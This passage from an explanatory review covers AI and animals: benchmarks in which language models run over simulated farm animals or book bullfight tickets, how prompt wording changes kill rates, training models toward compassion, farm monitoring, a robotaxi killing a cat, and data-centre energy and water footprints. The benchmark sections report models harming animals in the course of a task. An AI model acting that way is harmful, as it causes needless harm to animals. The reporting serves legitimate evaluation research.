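| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | no comparable run | 2.8–3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 3.6–4.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.2–99.4% |

Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. Without the moral instruction, all six reasoning models with comparable runs killed at least 84% of the animals they met. Claude Haiku 4.5 called a pig "just an obstacle" without the instruction, but at the same spot with the instruction it reasoned that "a pig is a living creature" and swerved. The instruction had little effect on the two models that can't reason in this way. When the researchers switched off Haiku's reasoning, its kill rate rose from 4.5%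 to 94.3% even with the instruction.

When given the moral instruction, most of the models spared most of the animals but still flattened nearly all the hay bales in their way, so they had not simply become more careful about everything. They seem to treat killing an animal as a moral matter, but only once something in the prompt has raised the subject of morality.

Adding the driving lines, which were left over from an earlier version of the game, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's kill rate from about 4% to 39% and Claude Sonnet 5's from about 3% to 18%. The line about flattening whatever the model drove over for free doesn't seem enough to explain the increase. The prompt repeated this information elsewhere, and deleting that line alone only lowered Gemini's rate to 31%, a change that could be chance. Filler text of the same length had no effect. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the section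 as a whole makes the model think like a machine operator following a manual. They conclude that moral instructions in a system prompt are fragile, which seems right for Gemini and Claude, although Terra and GPT-4o mini hardly changed.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a real farm. The prompt told the models to act as though the shift were real, but it also described a world in which driving over a cow does no damage to a tractor. A real farmer would lose a valuable animal and probably have to repair the machine. TAC's bookings were also simulated, and even a real ticket harms a bull only if ticket sales affect how many fights take place. Both tests measure the models' choices, not the effects on animals. Neither set of published results includes the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable series.

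### Pigs, boars and opossums

All nine models in HarvestBench killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points, and all nine killed boars more often than pigs. This appears to contradict *Speciesism in AI*, where models made excuses for harming farmed animals but refused to excuse harming other animals.

However, the two comparisons involve different animals. The "others" in the earlier experiment were cats, dogs and dolphins, while those on the simulated farm included opossums, mice and boars, some of which farmers regard as pests. No one has shown that a model would drive over a dog to spare a pig. MANTA's results are harder to reconcile with HarvestBench's because MANTA includes a wide range of wild animals, and they scored above farmed ones.

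The setting probably explains much of the remaining difference. Eating pigs is normal, and a model that has learned this will help with a recipe, whereas crushing a pig under a tractor wastes the farmer's property. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models spared farmed animals partly for their economic value, though none of the models gave this reason in its messages. If they are right, the pig's own interests may not have counted for much in either test. Researchers could easily check this by telling the model that the pigs are strays or that the boars belong to a sanctuary.

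### Tests written by advocates

Many of these researchers want AI to treat animals better, and some say so plainly. Jasmine Brazilek of Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) is an author of TAC, HarvestBench, MANTA and another benchmark, ANIMA. CaML also runs a public leaderboard of models' scores. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, which announced the leaderboard, lists putting pressure on AI companies as one of the leaderboard's aims. Singer and Tse, who made the ethical case for including animals, co-authored the 2022 experiments.

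The authors' sympathies can't affect the scoring in TAC and HarvestBench, because a program counts the bookings and kills. The UK AI Security Institute's *TAC Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the command for running TAC, so anyone who doubts the scores can check them. The authors' views matter more for what they chose to test, since a researcher worried mainly about preachy chatbots would have written a different test. All 13 TAC scenarios steer the model toward harming animals, and none steers it toward overstating a harm or refusing a harmless booking.

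### Training models to consider animals

If a few lines in a prompt can change a model's behaviour this much, a more lasting remedy would have to come from training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested two kinds of training on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They trained one copy on roughly 2,500 artificial documents, such as institutional reports, that associate being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. They trained another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then tested the models on ANIMA, a set of 26 questions about situations that affect animals. An AI judge marks each answer on up to 13 points, such as whether it suggests practical ways to reduce harm.

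The copy trained on documents scored 76.8% and the other 40.4%. But the documents were far longer and contained about 27 times as much relevant text, so the format may not explain the gap. The advantage also faded quickly. After further training on 2,500 ordinary examples unrelated to animals, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%. Companies normally do much more training than this before releasing a model, so the remedy's effect would have to be made to last through it.

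The lower score rose from 40.4% to 51.7% during training unrelated to animals, which suggests that ANIMA partly measures how well a model answers questions in general. The grading is another weakness, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both to write the documents and to grade the answers, and they haven't compared its grades with those of human experts. Documents by Gemini led to higher scores than documents by two other models. They take this as a sign of quality, but the judge may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own writing.

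The wording of training text affects a model's positions, as does the amount of text. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) reports an experiment with pairs of passages about animal welfare that differed in a single linguistic feature. Nine of the ten features significantly changed the positions a small model took after training on the passages. Advocates and the meat industry could both use this finding to write more influential articles.

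*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that a model trained to give real weight to animal suffering still answered coding and factual questions normally. When a user asked for help setting up a software project, it gave a technical answer and didn't mention animals. This offers some reassurance to companies that may fear such training would make a model bring up animals at every opportunity.

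Anthropic takes another approach, training its Claude models with a constitution that describes how they should behave. On CaML's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score for reasoning about animals, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had the worst. Faunalytics reports that CaML credits the constitution, but successive models differ in many ways and nobody has isolated the constitution's effect. In CaML's own comparison, a model trained on documents scored 0.358 and one trained in the constitutional style scored 0.305. The difference is significant but modest, and it favours the method CaML promotes. Models that reason well about animals may also not act accordingly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same generation as Opus 4.6, scored no higher than 40% on TAC until the system prompt mentioned animals.

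## Observed harms on farms and roads, and the measured environmental footprint

AI on farms is mostly software connected to cameras, microphones and movement sensors. In an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Singer and Tse describe systems that track animals' temperature, weight and growth and detect parasites, ulcers and injuries. Some systems also change the amount of feed, separate individuals from the group, or give a grazing animal an electric shock when it reaches the edge of its permitted area. On fish farms, image recognition can spot parasites and signs of over- or underfeeding, and the software then adjusts the feeders.

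### Health and crowding

AI health monitoring allows earlier treatment, but it also allows farms to crowd animals more tightly, and Singer and Tse expect the harm from crowding to outweigh the benefit of earlier treatment. Disease normally limits crowding, because one infection can wipe out a whole flock. They compare AI with the antimicrobial drugs that American farmers began adding to poultry feed in the late 1940s, which made much larger flocks and herds possible. They also report that several AI companies advertise tighter stocking as a benefit of their systems.

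The advertisements are good evidence of what vendors think farmers want, but they don't show how many farms added animals after installing a system. The comparison with drugs makes the mechanism credible. However, Coghlan and Parker date battery cages and automated sheds to around the 1950s, so drugs were only one cause of the change, and nobody can use that history to estimate the size of AI's effect.

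A farm can also improve its animals' health while confining them more tightly. Suppose a monitoring system cuts mortality before slaughter from 5% to 4% in a barn of 20,000 chickens, and the farmer responds by keeping 24,000. Deaths fall from 1,000 to 960, but each bird has a sixth less space. EU Directive 2007/43/EC already allows the highest stocking densities for meat chickens only on farms that have kept mortality low over several flocks, so a system that reduces deaths could help a farm qualify to keep its birds more crowded.

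Researchers who counted only deaths in a field study would record this barn as an improvement. To settle the question, they would also have to measure space, lameness and behaviour before and after installation, and compare the results with similar farms without the system.

Even that would leave out the extra animals that farms would raise if AI made meat cheaper and people bought more of it. Their number depends on how far AI cuts costs and how much more meat people buy when prices fall, and Singer and Tse estimate neither.

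### A cat in San Francisco

In October 2025 a driverless Waymo taxi killed KitKat, a cat that lived at a corner shop in San Francisco. Waymo said the cat darted under the car as it was pulling away. The case shows that a car equipped with sensors can still run over a cat, and it suggests a specific weakness for engineers to investigate, which is animals underneath a stationary car. It doesn't show that driverless cars are more dangerous to cats than human drivers are. Coghlan and Parker note that cars kill and injure millions of animals a year, and until recently people drove all of those cars.

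A fair comparison requires the number of animals killed per mile driven, and one death is a very weak basis for estimating that rate. If a fleet kills one cat over some distance, the usual 95% interval for the expected number of deaths over that distance is about 0.03 to 5.6, so the highest plausible rate is around 200 times the lowest.

The rate for human drivers is also hard to obtain, because a person who hits a cat at night may not notice, or may drive on without reporting it. A robotaxi's cameras run all the time, and journalists can ask its company about a collision. Comparing reported deaths would therefore make robotaxis look worse than they are. The comparison should also use miles driven in similar places, since a taxi in a city centre meets many cats and few deer. One solution would be to put the same cameras on human-driven cars in the same streets.

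Driverless cars could kill fewer animals per mile and still kill more in total. If they killed half as many per mile but cheap rides tripled the miles driven, deaths would rise by 50%.

### From mines to discarded servers

The environmental effects of AI begin with mining and refining the materials for chips and continue in the factories that make them. Data centres take up land and run day and night. Nearly all the electricity their servers use turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. The fans and backup generators can be noisy for people and animals nearby. In the United States, some developers are building gas-fired power plants on site because grid connections take too long.

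Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume that servers with AI chips last five years on average, and expect companies to ship 4.4 million of them to American data centres in 2030. Owners would have to reuse, recycle or dump a similar number around 2035. Envirotec's *UN report warns AI boom could intensify pressure on water* (2026) lists mineral extraction and electronic waste among AI's significant impacts, but most estimates cover only the electricity and water that data centres consume.

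Much of the water goes to cooling towers, which cool warm water by letting part of it evaporate. A dry cooler instead blows outside air over sealed pipes and needs almost no water after the first filling, but it has usually required more electricity. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, expects this trade-off to weaken because some new AI servers can run with coolant at 45°C, which outside air can cool efficiently in most climates. Masanet also warns that "closed-loop" cooling, a term data-centre companies like to use, can still use water because some closed systems spray it on the outside of the pipes.

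### Two formulas and one prompt

Analysts usually estimate emissions and water use with two formulas:

- **Emissions** = computing energy × overhead factor × carbon intensity of the electricity
- **Water** = computing energy × (on-site water per unit of computing energy + overhead factor × off-site water per unit of electricity)

The overhead factor is a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity that its computing equipment uses. Smith and colleagues put the American average in 2024 at 1.45, but only 1.145 for facilities that serve AI. A factor of 1.45 means that cooling and other losses add 45% to the computing equipment's electricity use. Off-site water use is mostly evaporation from power stations and reservoirs. The overhead factor applies to it because power stations supply the cooling equipment as well as the servers. The on-site figure doesn't need this adjustment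 because it already includes all the water the building uses.

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports Google's August 2025 figure that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps uses 0.26 millilitres of on-site water, or about five drops. At that rate, someone who sends 20 prompts a day uses about a teaspoonful daily, and a billion prompts use 260,000 litres.

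This leaves out the second half of the water formula, the water consumed off-site by power stations. As an illustration, a prompt might need 0.25 watt-hours of computing energy, with an overhead factor of 1.145 and power stations that consume 2 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. Off-site water use would then be 0.00025 × 1.145 × 2 litres, or 0.57 millilitres, bringing the total to 0.83 millilitres. If the electricity emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the prompt would also cause about 0.11 grams of emissions.

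Omitting off-site water also makes a large difference in published estimates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, calculated that training GPT-3 could evaporate 700,000 litres of water in Microsoft's data centres. With off-site water, the total was 5.4 million litres. Mistral, which counts both on-site and off-site water, estimates that a 400-token answer (roughly 300 words) from its chatbot uses 45 millilitres, about 170 times Google's figure. Off-site water alone probably can't explain so large a gap, so the companies must also differ in their methods, models or both.

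Google's figure also excludes training, and because it is a median, it doesn't reflect how much energy the heaviest uses take. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that video generation, reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. If 1% of queries each took 1,000 times as much energy as each of the others, they would use about ten times as much as the other 99% combined, and the median wouldn't change. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, plots simple text on a scale that ends at 0.4 watt-hours, but the chart that adds agents has a scale up to 60 watt-hours.

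The five-drop figure is therefore a fair answer to someone who feels guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe, but a poor guide to the industry's footprint.

### Electricity and emissions

Totals for past years are also estimates. De Vries-Gao explains in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* that operators don't report AI separately from their other computing, and often disclose too little to work out even their overall footprint. Smith and colleagues instead multiply the number of servers that manufacturers ship by the average power of each type, then add the overhead. Dodds reports De Vries-Gao's carbon estimate for AI in *AI data centers may have created as much pollution as New York*. Jones (2026) gives the AI-focused share of the IEA's projection in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. The United Nations University institute UNU-INWEH projects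 emissions for all data centres in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (2026).

| What the figure covers | Modelled, recent year | Projected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, all data centres, world | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh (2030) | IEA |
| Electricity, AI-focused data centres, world | about 155 TWh (2025) | 465 TWh (2030) | Jones |
| Electricity, all data centres, US | 192 TWh (2024) | 649 TWh (2030), range 521–843 | Smith and colleagues |
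| Emissions, all data centres, world | about 175 million tonnes | 350 million tonnes (2035) | IEA |
| Emissions, all data centres, world | – | 399 million tonnes (2030) | UNU-INWEH |
| Emissions, AI only, world | 33–80 million tonnes (2025) | – | Dodds |

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. The two figures marked "about" are derived from the IEA's projected growth, a tripling and a doubling.

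On these numbers, AI-focused data centres used roughly a third of all data-centre electricity in 2025 and will use about half in 2030. AI's actual share may differ, because companies also run AI in ordinary data centres and AI-focused ones may do other work. De Vries-Gao estimated AI's share at 15–20% for 2024, according to VU Amsterdam. Headlines that attribute the whole 950 TWh to AI overstate its electricity use in 2030 by a factor of about two.

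The American and global projections are hard to reconcile. If the United States used 649 TWh in 2030 and the world 950, the rest of the world would use about 300. That is only about 20% more than the roughly 250 TWh it used in 2025, even though many countries are building data centres. Smith and colleagues note that the IEA's 2025 projection for the US was far lower, at about 430 TWh. Their figure may be somewhat high because, lacking data on where companies install custom AI chips, they count all those shipped worldwide as going to American data centres. The IEA expects shortages of equipment and grid connections to hold back growth.

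The emissions projections disagree for another reason. UNU-INWEH and the IEA expect data centres to use almost the same amount of electricity in 2030, but UNU-INWEH projects higher emissions for that year than the IEA does for 2035, when data centres will presumably use even more electricity. UNU-INWEH must be assuming dirtier electricity or counting more of the emissions from producing it. The IEA expects data centres to cause about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035, which makes AI a modest but growing part of the climate problem.

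### Water, land and wildlife

Water estimates are far less certain. Masanet combined published studies' assumptions about American data centres in 2030 in different ways, and the resulting estimates of water use varied about 24-fold. Estimates of on-site use alone ranged from 66 billion to 1.5 trillion litres. The low estimate is based on slower growth in computing and a widespread shift to advanced liquid cooling, and the high one on faster growth and mostly evaporative cooling.

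Hydropower complicates the off-site part because reservoirs lose a lot of water to evaporation, and analysts have to decide how much of that loss to attribute to electricity. If they attribute all of it, the figure for American hydropower is 84 litres per kilowatt-hour. If they subtract the evaporation that would have occurred without the dam and divide the rest among the reservoir's uses, such as irrigation and flood control, the figure is 4.32 litres.

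Data Centre Review's *UN warns AI data centres cannot be judged on carbon alone* (2026) reports the UN institute's projection that data centres will have a water footprint of 9.3 trillion litres in 2030, equal to the basic domestic needs of 1.3 billion people. That is almost 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, whereas the fuel-burning and other common power plants in Masanet's review consume less than 5. Evaporation from reservoirs presumably explains much of the difference. Few of those people could have drunk that water, so the comparison with their needs is not very informative.

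Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, used about 4.9 billion litres of drinking water in 2024, according to *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026). At 0.26 millilitres per prompt, that would be enough for 52 billion Gemini prompts every day that year, so short chats can't account for much of the use.

These totals don't measure harm to rivers or species. A tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, but the effect of a litre of water depends on where and when someone takes it. Evaporating a million litres from a small stream in a dry August could kill fish, while evaporating the same amount from a large river in spring may harm nothing. Cooling towers tend to need the most water in hot weather, so annual averages can miss the weeks that matter most to wildlife. Masanet finds that analysts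 have rarely considered peak use.

Land figures have a similar limitation. The UN institute expects the land footprint to exceed 14,500 square kilometres by 2030, but area doesn't measure ecological harm. A solar farm on a former maize field can cover as much land as a warehouse on a drained wetland. Researchers can use footprints to decide where to look first. To demonstrate harm, they would need to count fish, birds or insects near a data centre before and after it opened, and at comparable sites without one. They could study the effects of noise in the same way.

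### Savings and the rebound effect

AI could also reduce environmental damage. The IEA calculates that well-documented uses, such as running factories more efficiently, could save more than 13 exajoules of energy in 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what all data centres are likely to use in 2030. But the saving depends on companies overcoming barriers such as a lack of digital skills and data, while AI's electricity demand already exists. AI's energy use is growing faster than its use to save energy, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

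The IEA also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise global energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. The upper end of that range would cancel the entire 3% saving. The IEA expects energy policy and technology to matter much more than either effect. This seems right, since extra demand does little harm to the climate if clean power meets it.

Making AI more efficient can increase its use through the rebound effect, in which people use more of something when it becomes cheaper. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the tenfold improvement had applied to all their work, they would have done 15 times as much as in 2024. Active users only tripled, so much of the increase presumably came from heavier uses, such as agents, and from training.

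Rebound explains only part of this growth, because models also became more useful and people would have used them more even at the old cost. No one can observe how much electricity AI would have used in 2025 if efficiency had not improved, but many of today's uses would probably have been too expensive. Smith and colleagues conclude more cautiously that growth in computing has more than offset the efficiency gains in hardware. That is enough to rule out the idea that better chips alone will shrink the footprint.

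The claimed benefits for wildlife often involve detection. Coghlan and Parker, for example, mention image recognition that helps find trafficked animals. If inspectors find more animals, those animals benefit, but traffickers may switch routes or catch more to replace the ones they lose. The number of animals taken from the wild is therefore a better measure than the number found.

On farms, the rebound effect can increase the number of animals as well as emissions. If software helps chickens grow on less feed and people eat more chicken because it is cheaper, part of the climate saving is lost and more chickens live in barns.
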